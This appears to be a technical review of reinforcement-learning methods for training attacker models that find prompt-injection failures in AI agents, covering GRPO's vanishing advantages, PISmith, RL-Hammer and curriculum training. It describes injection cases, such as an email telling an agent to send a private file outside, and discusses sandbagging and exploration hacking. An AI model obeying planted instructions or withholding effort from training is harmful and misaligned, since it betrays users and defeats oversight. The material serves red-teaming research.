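# Sparse reward when training models to find verified failures

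## Training an attacker on confirmed failures, and why the reward vanishes

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before deployment. Human testers still do much of this work on systems built from large language models, but researchers also train other models to do it. One way is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely.

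Here, an *attacker* is a model trained to produce inputs or situations that make another system, the *target*, fail. A *verifier*, ideally a short program that reads the state of the environment, checks whether the target failed. The attacker earns a reward of 1 if the verifier confirms a failure and 0 otherwise.

Rewarding only confirmed failures keeps opinion out of the reward, but against a strong target nearly every attempt earns 0, and an attacker that earns only zeros has nothing to learn from. Researchers have tried better learning algorithms, sequences of harder and harder targets, training attackers and defenders together, and partial credit for failed attempts that came close. Partial credit requires deciding what counts as close, and if another model decides, the reward may again contain the judgement that the verifier was meant to exclude.

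### One example: prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on an AI agent, a language model that reads documents and calls software tools on a user's behalf. The attacker plants an instruction in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will obey it as if it came from the user. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first among its top ten risks for language-model applications (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Climbing the Hill*).

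Suppose the target is an agent that manages a user's email, and the user asks it to summarize the week's messages. In one message from an outsider, the attacker model has planted an instruction to send a private file to an outside address. The target reads the inbox and acts, and then a program checks the environment's log of tool calls. The reward is 1 if the log shows that the email tool sent that file to that address.

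In Yin and colleagues' formulation, each training case *z* combines a user's task, the outside content the agent will read while doing it, and an injected task. The attacker produces a text *p*, and the reward *r(z, p)* is 1 if the target carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes the average of *r* over cases and attempts. This average is the single-attempt attack success rate (ASR@1) on the training cases, so training directly optimizes the quantity that red teamers want to raise. The attacker has only black-box access, meaning it can query the target but cannot see the target's weights or output probabilities.

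The check for a successful injection is strict. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) contrasts injections with jailbreaks, which get a chat model to answer a request it should refuse. Automated jailbreak methods can optimize a continuous quantity, the probability that the target's reply opens with words of agreement. An injection has to produce a specific tool call with the correct parameters, and a target can become more compliant in general without making that call. AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers 97 user tasks in banking, travel, workspace and Slack settings, uses code to check whether the agent executed the injected task. In the email example, the attacker's reward is 0 whether the target drafts the message without sending it, sends the file to a mistyped address, or does not respond to the planted instruction.

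### Why designers want a checked reward

A working injection against a strong agent is hard to find and easy to recognize. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, describes the general pattern. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check; a team may spend years on the code of a large website, while a layperson can tell quickly whether the site works. From this he draws what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

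1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The check tracks the quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
5. The reward is continuous, so that it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

The injection check does fairly well on the first four. Anyone who reads the log will agree on whether the call is there, and a program can process many logs in parallel. The program runs in an instant, but speed is limited because the target has to work through the whole task first. The result is also noisy. An agent that samples its replies may follow a planted instruction once and ignore the same text the next time, so a single 1 or 0 only roughly measures how good the attack was.

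A binary check does not meet the fifth condition, because it cannot rank attempts that all pass or all fail. Wei acknowledges that most popular benchmarks do not meet it either, but notes that averaging the binary reward over many examples gives a continuous score. This score can be used to compare attackers, provided that some of the examples succeed. If they all fail, the average is zero, and running the same failed text against the target a hundred times does not help if it fails every time.

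Designers accept the sparse reward because a program that looks for one line in a log has no biases for the attacker to play to. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that evaluation matters so much to automating a kind of work because developers can train directly on the evaluation signal. He also lists ways evaluation goes wrong, including sycophancy, where the output plays to the evaluator's biases, and reward hacking, where the model cheats its way to a good score. Both are risks when a language model judges how promising an attack looks.

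The reward still depends on some human judgement. A person decided which tool call counts as forbidden and wrote the code that detects it, and that code can have bugs. A reward of 1 also doesn't show how serious the failure is or whether a real outsider would have tried the attack. But the designer makes these decisions once, openly, before training begins, so no one's opinion of an individual attack affects the reward.

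### How attempts become an update

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write. Most of this work uses policy-gradient methods, which sample texts from the model, score them, and adjust the model's weights to make texts with good scores more probable and texts with bad scores less probable. The direction and strength of each adjustment depend on the *advantage*, which is how much better or worse a text scored than a baseline expectation.

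Learning therefore depends on what the attacker samples. If the attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a particular text that would defeat the target, in practice it will never sample that text during training. The text will then never earn its reward, and its probability will rise only by accident.

Earlier practice took the baseline from a second network trained to predict the reward, often about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, introduced a cheaper substitute under the name group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The method samples a group of outputs for the same question, 64 of them in that paper, and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

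advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token of an output receives that output's advantage, which is positive if the output's reward was above the group's average and negative if it was below.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on how many attempts in the group succeeded. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a success as the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. If one of eight injection attempts on the email case succeeds, its advantage is √7, about 2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. If four succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. Training therefore reinforces a lone success strongly, which is what a red teamer would want.

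If all eight attempts fail, the mean reward is 0, and so is each reward minus the mean. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. All eight advantages are therefore 0, as they are when all eight attempts succeed. GRPO's update then contains only a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. At the start of training the model is still at that point, so the attacker does not change.

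The original GRPO rarely had this problem because *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model, whose graded scores are seldom identical across a group. Ties became common when researchers kept the algorithm but replaced the graded score with a yes-or-no verifier.

When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, adding imaginary rewards can make the advantages nonzero, but it doesn't distinguish between the attempts. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tested this on groups in which every attempt succeeds. It added one, two or three imaginary zero rewards to each group, which made the real attempts' advantages positive and equal. All three variants did worse than plain GRPO on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The paper did not test groups of failures, but the same reasoning should hold there. An imaginary success would push all eight real attempts down equally, whether the target nearly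 sent the file or ignored the message. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, but its advantages still vanish when all the rewards in a group are the same.

In a small question-answering experiment, *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) first gave a model a reward of 1 for an answer that matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, using groups of four on a single GPU. Almost no answer matched, and the total reward never rose above the 0.2 available for correct formatting. The experimenters then switched to a score based on the words an answer shares with the reference. By the fifth training step, the task reward was 0.23 and varied within groups, which made learning possible. This graded reward meets Wei's fifth condition, but a program could compute the partial credit because it had the right answer to compare against,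 which someone looking for an unknown injection does not have.

### How often a group carries any signal

Yin and colleagues call a group *informative* if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. The chance of drawing one follows from elementary probability. Let *s* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds on a given case, and let the group hold *K* independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − *s*)^*K*, and all of them succeed with probability *s*^*K*. Everything else is informative:

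P(informative) = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

For groups of eight the formula gives these values:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (*s*) | Chance that a group of 8 is informative | Attempts per informative group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.077 | about 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0080 | about 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | about 10,000 |

If one attempt in ten succeeds, more than half of all groups are informative. If one in ten thousand succeeds, the attacker gets only one informative group per 10,000 attempts, and each attempt requires running the target agent through a whole task. A training step that covers 32 cases with eight attempts each makes 256 attempts, so informative groups are about 39 steps apart. The steps in between use as much compute but provide no training signal.

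Larger groups do not help the attacker. When *s* is very small, the chance that a group is informative is close to *K* times *s*, so doubling the group size doubles both that chance and the number of attempts, and each informative group still takes about 1/*s* attempts. With groups of 64 and *s* at 0.0001, about 0.6% of groups are informative, which again works out at roughly 10,000 attempts for each.

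The formula also applies to only one case at a time, so an attacker's average success rate across cases doesn't determine how many of its groups are informative. Suppose two attackers both succeed on 10% of attempts. The first has a 10% chance on every case, and 57% of its groups of eight are informative. The second always succeeds on a tenth of the cases and never on the rest, so none of its groups is informative. Real training looks like a mixture of the two. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) measured a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of short programming problems and found that 83% of attempts earned nothing and 74% of groups carried no signal. If every problem had been equally hard, a little under half of groups of four (the size in the paper's illustration) would have carried no signal. The gap suggests that many of the problems were out of the model's reach while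 others were easy for it. A red team's attacker can therefore have a respectable average success rate and still learn nothing from a large set of cases.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This is consistent with the missing signal hurting the final result, but it is weak evidence about cause, since a model that is worse for any reason will also fail completely on more problems.

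### Sparse reward and cold start

Long runs of zeros arise in two situations that call for different remedies. With a *sparse reward*, the attacker occasionally succeeds, so it can learn if it makes enough attempts, and a better algorithm may learn more from each one. In a *cold start*, the untrained attacker never succeeds, so even a better algorithm has nothing to learn from. *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls problems with a success rate at or near zero a "dead zone". A realistic number of samples from these problems yields almost no signal, and if the success rate is exactly zero, no number of samples yields any.

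Yin and colleagues report cold starts against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. They used two existing reinforcement-learning methods to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen attacker against these models. The benchmark had 560 injection cases with ten attempts at each, and all 5,600 attempts failed for every combination of method and target.

Even so, 5,600 failures do not prove that success was impossible. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a true success rate of up to about one in 2,000 would be consistent with this result at the 95% confidence level. Telling a rate of zero from a rate of one in 10,000 would take many more attempts. So whether an attacker faces a sparse reward or a cold start depends partly on how many attempts the budget allows. The distinction still matters because a method that learns well from rare successes may not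 help an attacker that has none.

### Can a model learn whatever people can check?

Verified rewards are appealing because of a broader claim. Carlsmith (2023), in *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, considers the idea that, with rare exceptions, existing training techniques can get a model to do any task that it is able to do and that people can check. He limits the claim to models that are not wildly superhuman. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability, and in his usage it need not be deliberate.

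His example, borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman, resembles the injection check. Someone owns a computer that they do not know how to hack, and a blue banana can appear on its screen only if somebody has hacked it. A model has the skill to do this but would hate to. Under the hypothesis, the model's trainers can probably make the banana appear. The knowledge is already in the model, the banana provides a training signal, and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) can reinforce whatever produces it.

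Carlsmith's main objection is the exploration problem. If the model only ever shows failed attempts, and the trainers do not know what a successful one involves, they have nothing to reward. He contrasts this with tasks the trainers can perform themselves, where they can demonstrate the right behaviour and train the model to copy it. One reply to the objection is that a reluctant model could seldom be sure which tasks its trainers cannot do, and would risk being retrained on demonstrations if it guessed wrong. Carlsmith observes that this reply gives up part of the point, since the model would then perform well because of its uncertainty rather than the training signal. He says he is unsure whether the hypothesis is true. Evan Hubinger makes the corresponding assumption explicit in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, where he says that a test that fine-tunes a model by reinforcement learning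 relies on there being "no exploration hacking", meaning that the model does not avoid the behaviour that would earn reward.

Nothing suggests that the attacker in the injection experiments was holding back. It was a small model whose first guesses were bad. Still, learning stops when *s* is zero, whether or not the attacker is holding back. Demonstrations would help where somebody already has a working attack, but there may be none to copy for a target that no one has broken yet.

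The hypothesis also covers only models that can do the task, and a run of zero rewards does not show whether a model can. A red team that finds no failures may have a robust target, or an attacker that never began to learn. In Yin and colleagues' case the attacker was the problem, because the same small model broke both targets after they first trained it against weaker ones.

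## What better algorithms can do when success is rare, and when it never occurs

When an attacker gets almost no reward, its designers can try a better learning algorithm before they change the reward. This helps a great deal if the attacker sometimes succeeds. PISmith, a modified form of GRPO, produced an attacker that beat a well-defended model on most attempts, while an attacker trained with plain GRPO almost never did. If the attacker never succeeds (a cold start), a better algorithm may not help at all, as a 2025 experiment with a small model and a graph puzzle showed. Neither experiment rewarded failed attempts for seeming promising.

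### How rare successes go to waste

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng et al., 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to write prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to resist them. The attacker went through 100 training cases ten times and wrote 15 injections per case each time, 15,000 in total. Under plain GRPO, the mean reward stayed near zero throughout training.

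One reason was a collapse in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A high-entropy attacker writes many different texts. When one wording happens to work, GRPO makes it more probable, and if few others succeed, the attacker soon writes little else. That wording may work on only a handful of cases, but by then the attacker has stopped trying alternatives. Fifteen near-copies of one text also tend to get the same reward, so the advantages vanish again.

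GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model seems as if it should prevent this. The penalty is a measure called the KL divergence, which splits into two parts, where H stands for entropy:

KL(attacker, starting model) = −H(attacker) + H(attacker, starting model)

Minimizing the first part raises the attacker's entropy, which is desirable. The second part, the cross-entropy, penalizes texts that the starting model would be unlikely to write. A general-purpose model is unlikely to write effective injections, so this penalty discourages the attacker from writing the texts it needs to find. PISmith therefore drops the KL penalty and keeps only an entropy term.

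Yin and colleagues also argue that the many failures drown out the few successes. Within a single group, though, the failures together have only as much weight as the successes, because GRPO's advantages always add up to zero. If one injection in a group of 15 succeeds, it gets an advantage of √14, or about 3.74, and the 14 failures get about −0.27 each, or −3.74 in total. The attacker learns very little about what to write instead from knowing that a particular text failed, so half of the weight in the update goes to information of little use.

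### PISmith's two changes to GRPO

PISmith's entropy bonus becomes stronger as the mean reward falls. Let *m* be the mean reward in the current training step and τ a threshold, set at 0.5. The strength of the bonus is

β = β_base + (β_max − β_base) × (τ − *m*)/τ if *m* < τ, and β = β_base otherwise

With the defaults of 0.001 for β_base and 0.01 for β_max, the strength β is 0.01 when every attempt fails, 0.0055 when a quarter succeed, and 0.001 once half succeed. The training loss includes −β × H, where H is the entropy, so higher entropy lowers the loss. This term applies only while the entropy is below a cap of 0.5. Without a cap, the term would dominate the update whenever the reward was near zero, and the attacker would end up writing strings of random words.

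PISmith also multiplies the advantage of each successful attempt by a weight γ. In this formula *m* is the mean reward of the group:

γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1) × (τ − *m*)/τ if *m* < τ, and γ = 1 otherwise

By default, γ_max is 5. In the group with one success in 15, γ is about 4.5, which raises the success's advantage from 3.74 to 16.7. The failures' combined weight stays at 3.74. As successes become common, γ falls to 1 and the advantages become the same as in ordinary GRPO.

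If all 15 attempts fail, the weighting has no success to multiply. If entropy is below the cap, the entropy bonus is at full strength and makes the attacker's next texts more varied. This can raise the chance of a first success, but the bonus depends only on how varied the texts are, not on how the target reacted to them. If entropy is above the cap, the update is zero.

### What each change contributed

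The 13 benchmarks used to test the PISmith attacker come from *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The target's task is to answer questions about a document, summarize it or do something similar, while the injected task is to write something else. The attacker trained on only one of the benchmarks. The table gives average single-attempt success rates (ASR@1) against Meta-SecAlign-8B.

| Training method | Average ASR@1 |
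|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% |
| DAPO | 14% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |
| EPO | 50% |
| PISmith without the extra weight on successes | 57% |
| PISmith | 87% |

Giving successes extra weight achieves little without the entropy bonus, presumably because the attacker stops producing new successes to weight. With the bonus, the weighting adds another 30 points. The effect of the bonus itself is less certain, because plain GRPO kept the KL penalty and PISmith removes it. Some of the improvement from 5% to 57% may come from removing the penalty.

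DAPO and EPO are general-purpose methods developed for reasoning tasks. DAPO filters out groups in which every attempt got the same reward, and against a strong defence this removes almost the whole batch early in training. Yin and colleagues attribute DAPO's poor score to this loss of data. But groups in which every attempt failed contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, even when they are kept. PISmith probably benefits from keeping them because it can still apply its entropy bonus to their texts.

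The weighting is also easy to overdo. The average success rate was 57% with no weighting, 67% with γ_max at 2, 87% at 5, and only 20% at 10. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to a handful of early successes, which the entropy bonus is meant to prevent. Changing the entropy cap or the threshold τ did much less harm, and the average stayed at 75% or above. The researchers used the same defaults for every other target and benchmark without retuning, but a red team that picked a poor value for γ_max could easily conclude that the method doesn't work.

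### The result against GPT-5-nano

InjecAgent is a benchmark of agents that use tools. Each case tests one decision: the agent has just read a tool's output containing an injection, and the question is what it does next. PISmith's closest competitor here was RL-Hammer, an earlier method that also uses GRPO and trains against an undefended model alongside the real target. These are the ASR@1 figures:

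| Target | Plain GRPO | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 61% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano | 11% | 86% | 95% |

GPT-5-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, was the hardest target for RL-Hammer and PISmith. Fixed templates never worked on it, but the plain GRPO attacker succeeded on 11% of attempts. Training from the same base model could therefore produce some successes, and PISmith had to learn more from them.

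PISmith's lead over plain GRPO is too large to be luck, but its nine-point lead over RL-Hammer is less certain. PISmith follows RL-Hammer's data split, and *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on defending agents, describes the split in RL-Hammer's code as 310 training, 100 validation and 100 test cases. If both attackers were tested on 100 cases, and ten attempts at a case give no more information than one, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 17 points. This interval accounts for luck in the choice of test cases but not in the training runs.

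RL-Hammer's second target also increases the number of training queries. In the Meta-SecAlign experiment, RL-Hammer needed about 30,000, compared with 15,000 for PISmith. PISmith's main advantage may therefore be that it gets similar or better results without a helper model.

Other researchers have since run PISmith. *AutoDojo* (2026) trained it on the published schedule against a GPT-4o-mini agent with various defences. PISmith did substantially better than it had on a smaller budget, though *AutoDojo*'s own attack remained the strongest against eight of the defences. *PIPETTE* (2026), which used generated attacks to train more robust agents, found that PISmith compromised more of the training tasks than RL-Hammer did. But agents trained on PISmith's examples had a higher worst-case attack success rate in three of four settings. *PIPETTE* hypothesises that an entropy bonus encourages variety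 in wording rather than in strategy. An attacker can earn the bonus by phrasing one idea in many ways, so a red team that wants a broad range of failures may get many versions of the same one.

### Who decided that an attack had succeeded

PISmith's reward is always 0 or 1, but sometimes a language model decides which, rather than a program. On the 13 PIArena benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini reads the injected task and the target's response and answers yes or no. It is instructed to accept a response that follows the main intent of the injected task, even if some details differ. The tasks involve inserting a phishing link or an advertisement into the answer, telling the user that their access has expired, or imitating a server error. A program could search for an exact link or error code, but a person or model has to read a sentence to tell whether it promotes a product.

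On AgentDojo, a program decides whether an attack succeeded. A program could also check harmful actions on InjecAgent, since *InjecAgent* (2024) defines an attack as successful if the agent's next action is to execute the harmful tool. It is unclear whether PISmith applied that rule, because an appendix attributes every success decision in the paper to GPT-4o-mini, which conflicts with the main text's account of AgentDojo. The 95% against GPT-5-nano may therefore be based on the decisions of either a program or a judge model.

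PISmith's reward is therefore not fully verified. It gives no partial credit, but on the 13 benchmarks a language model judges success instead of a verifier. The judge's task is fairly easy, since deciding whether a response contains an advertisement is simpler than deciding how close a failed attack came to working. Yin and colleagues asked two people to label 200 responses without seeing the judge's answers. The two agreed with each other on all 200 and with the judge on 196. In the other four cases, the judge had accepted a response that the people considered partial or ambiguous.

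Yin and colleagues conclude that at most 2% of the judge's decisions are false positives. This is somewhat optimistic, because four errors in a sample of 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Either rate is too small to explain a difference between 5% and 87%. But even a 2% error rate could do harm early in training. If one attack in 1,000 works and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the failures, about 20 of every 21 rewards would go to failed attacks, and PISmith's weighting would amplify each of those rewards by a factor of up to five. The attacker would then learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. The human labels suggest that this did not happen here, but a program that checks for one specific tool call carries much less of this risk.

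On AgentDojo, where a program checks for success, PISmith reached 62% against GPT-4o-mini and 24% against GPT-5-nano, while the best fixed template reached 23% and 2%. That comparison included no other reinforcement-learning method, so it does not show whether PISmith's two changes to GRPO, the entropy bonus and the weighting, were responsible for the higher rates. The evidence for those changes comes from the 13 benchmarks that used the judge.

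### A puzzle that the model never solves

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses a path-finding task with an unambiguous check. The paths are in a star graph, where several branches lead out from a central node and never split. The model receives the graph as a jumbled list of connected pairs of nodes, along with the centre and the tip of one branch, and has to write out the path between them. The main task, Degree-10-Path-10, has ten branches with ten nodes on each. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct path and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

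The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (1.5 billion parameters), never found the path. A model that chose a branch at random and followed it to the end without error would be right about one time in ten, so the untrained model's failure suggests that it could not reliably trace even a single branch.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four ways of training it:

- Dr. GRPO is a simple variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.
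- VinePPO gives separate credit to each step of an attempt.
- Rewarding Progress also gives credit step by step, but uses a second model, called the prover, to measure how much each step helped.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning aims for at least one success among several attempts, which encourages the model to vary its answers.

All four still had a success rate of zero at the end, even though Prakash and Buvanesh trained VinePPO and Rewarding Progress for about five times as long, because each of their iterations takes about five times as long. The methods did work on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time. All four learned the task there, and VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO. At a 20% success rate, about two thirds of groups of five attempts contain both a success and a failure, so even the simplest method had plenty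 to learn from.

### Why rewards for each step were silent

Step-level rewards look like a natural answer to sparse reward, because they seem to give the model feedback long before it finishes. VinePPO obtains them by *rollouts*, which means stopping at some point in an attempt and letting the model complete it several times from there. The value *V* of that point is the share of completions that the verifier accepts. The credit for a step is the change in value:

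credit for step *i* = *V*(after step *i*) − *V*(before step *i*)

In this experiment, each value came from three rollouts. If one of three rollouts started before a step succeeds and two of three started after it do, the step earns a credit of one third. If no rollout ever succeeds, both values are zero at every step, so every credit is zero too. The extra rollouts only add calls to the same verifier, and each call returns 0.

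The same would happen to an injection attacker. Its trainers could stop it halfway through a text, let it finish the text in several ways and run the target on each version. If the target resisted every version, they would have used several times as many queries without learning whether one first half was better than another.

Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed in a more visible way, because it can change the model even when every attempt fails. It pushes down the probability of failed answers with the weight

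*N*(1 − *p*^(*N*−1)) / (1 − *p*^*N*)

where *p* is the chance that one attempt fails and *N* is the number of attempts that the method plans for, eight in this experiment. The model soon began to repeat the same characters over and over. Prakash and Buvanesh attribute this to very large negative updates when failure is almost certain. With *N* at eight, though, the formula gives a weight between 7 and 8 whatever the failure rate. What changes as *p* approaches 1 is that no successes remain to pull the model in a better direction. Limiting the weights to 3 did not rescue the method, and neither did a stronger KL penalty, which kept the text stable but left the success rate at zero.

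### A prover that could solve the puzzle did not help

Rewarding Progress uses the same formula for credit as VinePPO, but a prover carries out the rollouts. By default, the prover is the untrained model with four tries at each completion. Since the untrained model never solved the puzzle, the credits were zero too. Prakash and Buvanesh then replaced it with better provers. One, which they trained on graphs with five branches of five nodes, solved about 65% of the large graphs. Another, which they trained on an equal mixture of those graphs and the large ones, solved about 85%.

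These provers did supply a signal, with nonzero credits about 50% and 60% of the time. But the model in training still never solved a large graph, and its answers again often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

The experiment shows that a plentiful signal is not always useful. Prakash and Buvanesh believe that the provers were too unlike the model they were meant to guide. Credit from a prover measures whether a step helps *the prover* to finish, which is of little use to a model that cannot take the next step. This explanation fits the result, but the experiment did not test it against others, such as a bad setting for the strength of the progress reward.

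Even if a better-matched prover had worked, these two would have been a strange way to solve the problem. The prover trained only on small graphs already solved 65% of the large ones, so anyone with such a model can keep training it on the large graphs with the ordinary reward.

### Adding easier graphs

Something similar finally worked. Prakash and Buvanesh went back to Dr. GRPO and, without changing the algorithm or the reward, filled half of the training set with graphs that had five branches of five nodes. The model could earn rewards on these, and after training on the mixture it could also solve the large graphs.

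Other easy graphs did not help. On graphs with two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which is enough there but usually fails on a graph with ten branches. On graphs with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connected pairs, so it did not need to follow a long branch or back out of a wrong one. In both cases the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half.

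An easier task therefore helps only if it can be solved in a way that also works on the hard one. A designer might guess which sizes of star graph meet this condition, but for most tasks it is hard to know beforehand. Prakash and Buvanesh avoided having to choose by mixing all three kinds of easier graph with the large ones in equal parts, and the model learned to solve everything in the mixture. They suggest that the easier graphs teach reusable skills, such as following a branch to its tip and then backtracking. The model can then search among combinations of these skills, which are far fewer than the possible token sequences.

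PISmith's results include a milder example of the same effect. An attacker trained on AgentDojo's workspace tasks succeeded on 24% of attempts against GPT-5-nano. Adding cases from a second agent benchmark to the training set raised this to 52%, with no change to the algorithm. The attacker was already succeeding sometimes, and the added cases were not necessarily easier, so the result suggests that varied training cases help, but it doesn't show that adding cases helps an attacker that never succeeds.

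### Where the missing information can come from

If a training signal depends only on the verifier's answers and every answer is 0, it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one, however the algorithm combines the answers. This follows from logic, and the star-graph experiment illustrates it. The signal can be zero for every attempt, as in GRPO, or make every attempt less likely, as in Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning. PISmith's entropy bonus avoids the zero update only because it also depends on the attacker's own probabilities, which contain no information about the target's weaknesses.

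Information about what would work has to come from somewhere else. Easier tasks can supply it, and every reward still comes from the original verifier. People can also supply it in advance. PISmith gives its attacker a prompt that suggests a general line of attack. Geng and colleagues start their search for injections from a library of ten strategies, because plain instructions rarely get past a strict defence. A demonstration of a working attack would serve the same purpose, though Prakash and Buvanesh excluded demonstrations from their experiment. The remaining option is to score failed attempts by something other than the verifier's result.

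Unlike the logical point, the remedy depends on the size of the model and the choice of puzzle. Prakash and Buvanesh tested one artificial task on one small model, for at most 24 hours or 1,000 iterations in a standard run, and wrote their own versions of methods that had no official code. They leave open whether the results carry over to mathematics or programming, although they mention concurrent work by Sun and colleagues that used a similar strategy to escape zero reward. Nobody seems to have repeated the star-graph experiment with a larger model yet. The closest evidence from red teaming is the cold start in Yin and colleagues' *Climbing the Hill*, where the attacker broke two recent OpenAI models only after training on weaker targets.

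Easier tasks are also harder to create in red teaming than in a puzzle whose difficulty depends on two numbers. Yin and colleagues point out in *PISmith* that the difficulty of an injection depends largely on the target and its defences, which the attacker's trainers cannot easily adjust, though they can start with a different target.

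## Training against a sequence of harder targets

An attacker that always fails against a strong target may still succeed against a weaker one, and a program can confirm those successes in the same way. Two groups have used this to get training started. One trained an attacker on a weak and a strong target together, and its success rate against GPT-4o rose from 0% to 98%. The other trained a small attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets and broke two models against which direct training had produced no successes.

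### A weak and a strong target together

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduces RL-Hammer, which trains an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write prompt injections. A program parses the target's output and gives a reward of 1 if the target called the intended tool with the correct parameters. With plain GRPO, the attacker's success rate reached about 60% against an undefended Llama model of the same size but stayed near zero against models with defences.

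Starting on the weak model and then switching did not work. The attacker overfitted to the weak model and earned almost nothing from GPT-4o, even when training continued there. Partway through training on the weak model, though, it occasionally wrote injections that also worked on a defended one. Wen and colleagues therefore ran every injection against both targets from the beginning. In their reward, α is a number between 0 and 1:

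| Which target fails | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the strong target | α |
| Only the weak target | 1 − α |
| Neither | 0 |

At first the strong target resists everything, so each injection earns 1 − α or 0 and the attacker learns to beat the weak target. Suppose that later all eight injections in a group beat the weak target and one also beats the strong target, so seven earn 1 − α and one earns 1. GRPO then gives the double success an advantage of √7, the same as a lone success would get under a yes-or-no reward. But if none of the eight beats the strong target, all the rewards are equal and there is again no training signal. The attacker therefore has to come across an injection that beats the strong target while it is still learning to beat the weak one.

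This reward is graded, but nobody has to estimate how close an attempt came, because a reward of 1 − α means that a program confirmed a failure in the weak target. Wen and colleagues also tried a "hard" reward, presumably given only when both targets fail, and the attacker learned more slowly and ended up much weaker. An extra reward for correct formatting, which a program can also check, backfired. Even when this reward was small, the attacker concentrated on the format and neglected the attack.

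On 100 test cases from InjecAgent, the attacker succeeded against GPT-4o 0% of the time before training, 0% after training against the weak Llama model alone, and 98% after joint training. It reached 72% against GPT-5 in a run that added GPT-5-mini as a training target. An attacker trained against GPT-5-mini but not GPT-5 scored 0% on GPT-5. Wen and colleagues say that RL-Hammer reached at least 80% on every target, but their own results include 72% on GPT-5 and 77% on Claude-4-Sonnet.

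AgentDojo, where the agent has many more tools to choose from, was harder. RL-Hammer succeeded on 51% of cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude-3.5-Sonnet. These rates are closer to the maximum than they look, because the two agents completed only 63% and 40% of the injected tasks when the user asked for them directly.

### Moving from one target to the next

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues went back to training on one target at a time. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark that *AgentDyn* (2026) describes as an open-ended sandbox similar to AgentDojo. Its 60 user tasks involve shopping, GitHub repositories and everyday errands, and they force the agent to change its plan as it works. The benchmark also has 560 injection cases. According to *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), it checks for success with code that compares the environment before and after the attack, without calling a language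 model.

The attacker was a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on the 180 GitHub cases. Each stage started with the attacker from the previous stage and trained it with the PISmith algorithm. Only the target changed between stages, while the reward, the training cases and the attacker's instructions stayed the same.

Yin and colleagues state one requirement for each stage. Let Λ be the average chance, across the training cases, that a group of *K* injections is informative, meaning that it contains both a success and a failure. Before stage ℓ begins, the attacker from stage ℓ − 1 must satisfy

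Λ(attacker after stage ℓ − 1, target ℓ) ≥ τ

where τ is some minimum above zero. In other words, the attacker must already beat the next target now and then. The same rule appears in general advice on reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 account of practical lessons from training language models, recommends starting at a difficulty where a model's attempts disagree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that stayed at zero until its designers gave the model an easier starting task and a path up from it.

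Yin and colleagues do not calculate Λ or choose a value for τ. They freeze the attacker, make ten attempts at each training case against the proposed target, and go ahead if any attempt succeeds. This takes 1,800 runs of the target, far fewer than a failed training stage would waste. Their procedure for building the whole sequence is:

1. Take the current attacker, which at the start is the untrained model, and freeze it.
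2. Test it on the training cases against the final target and the other candidates.
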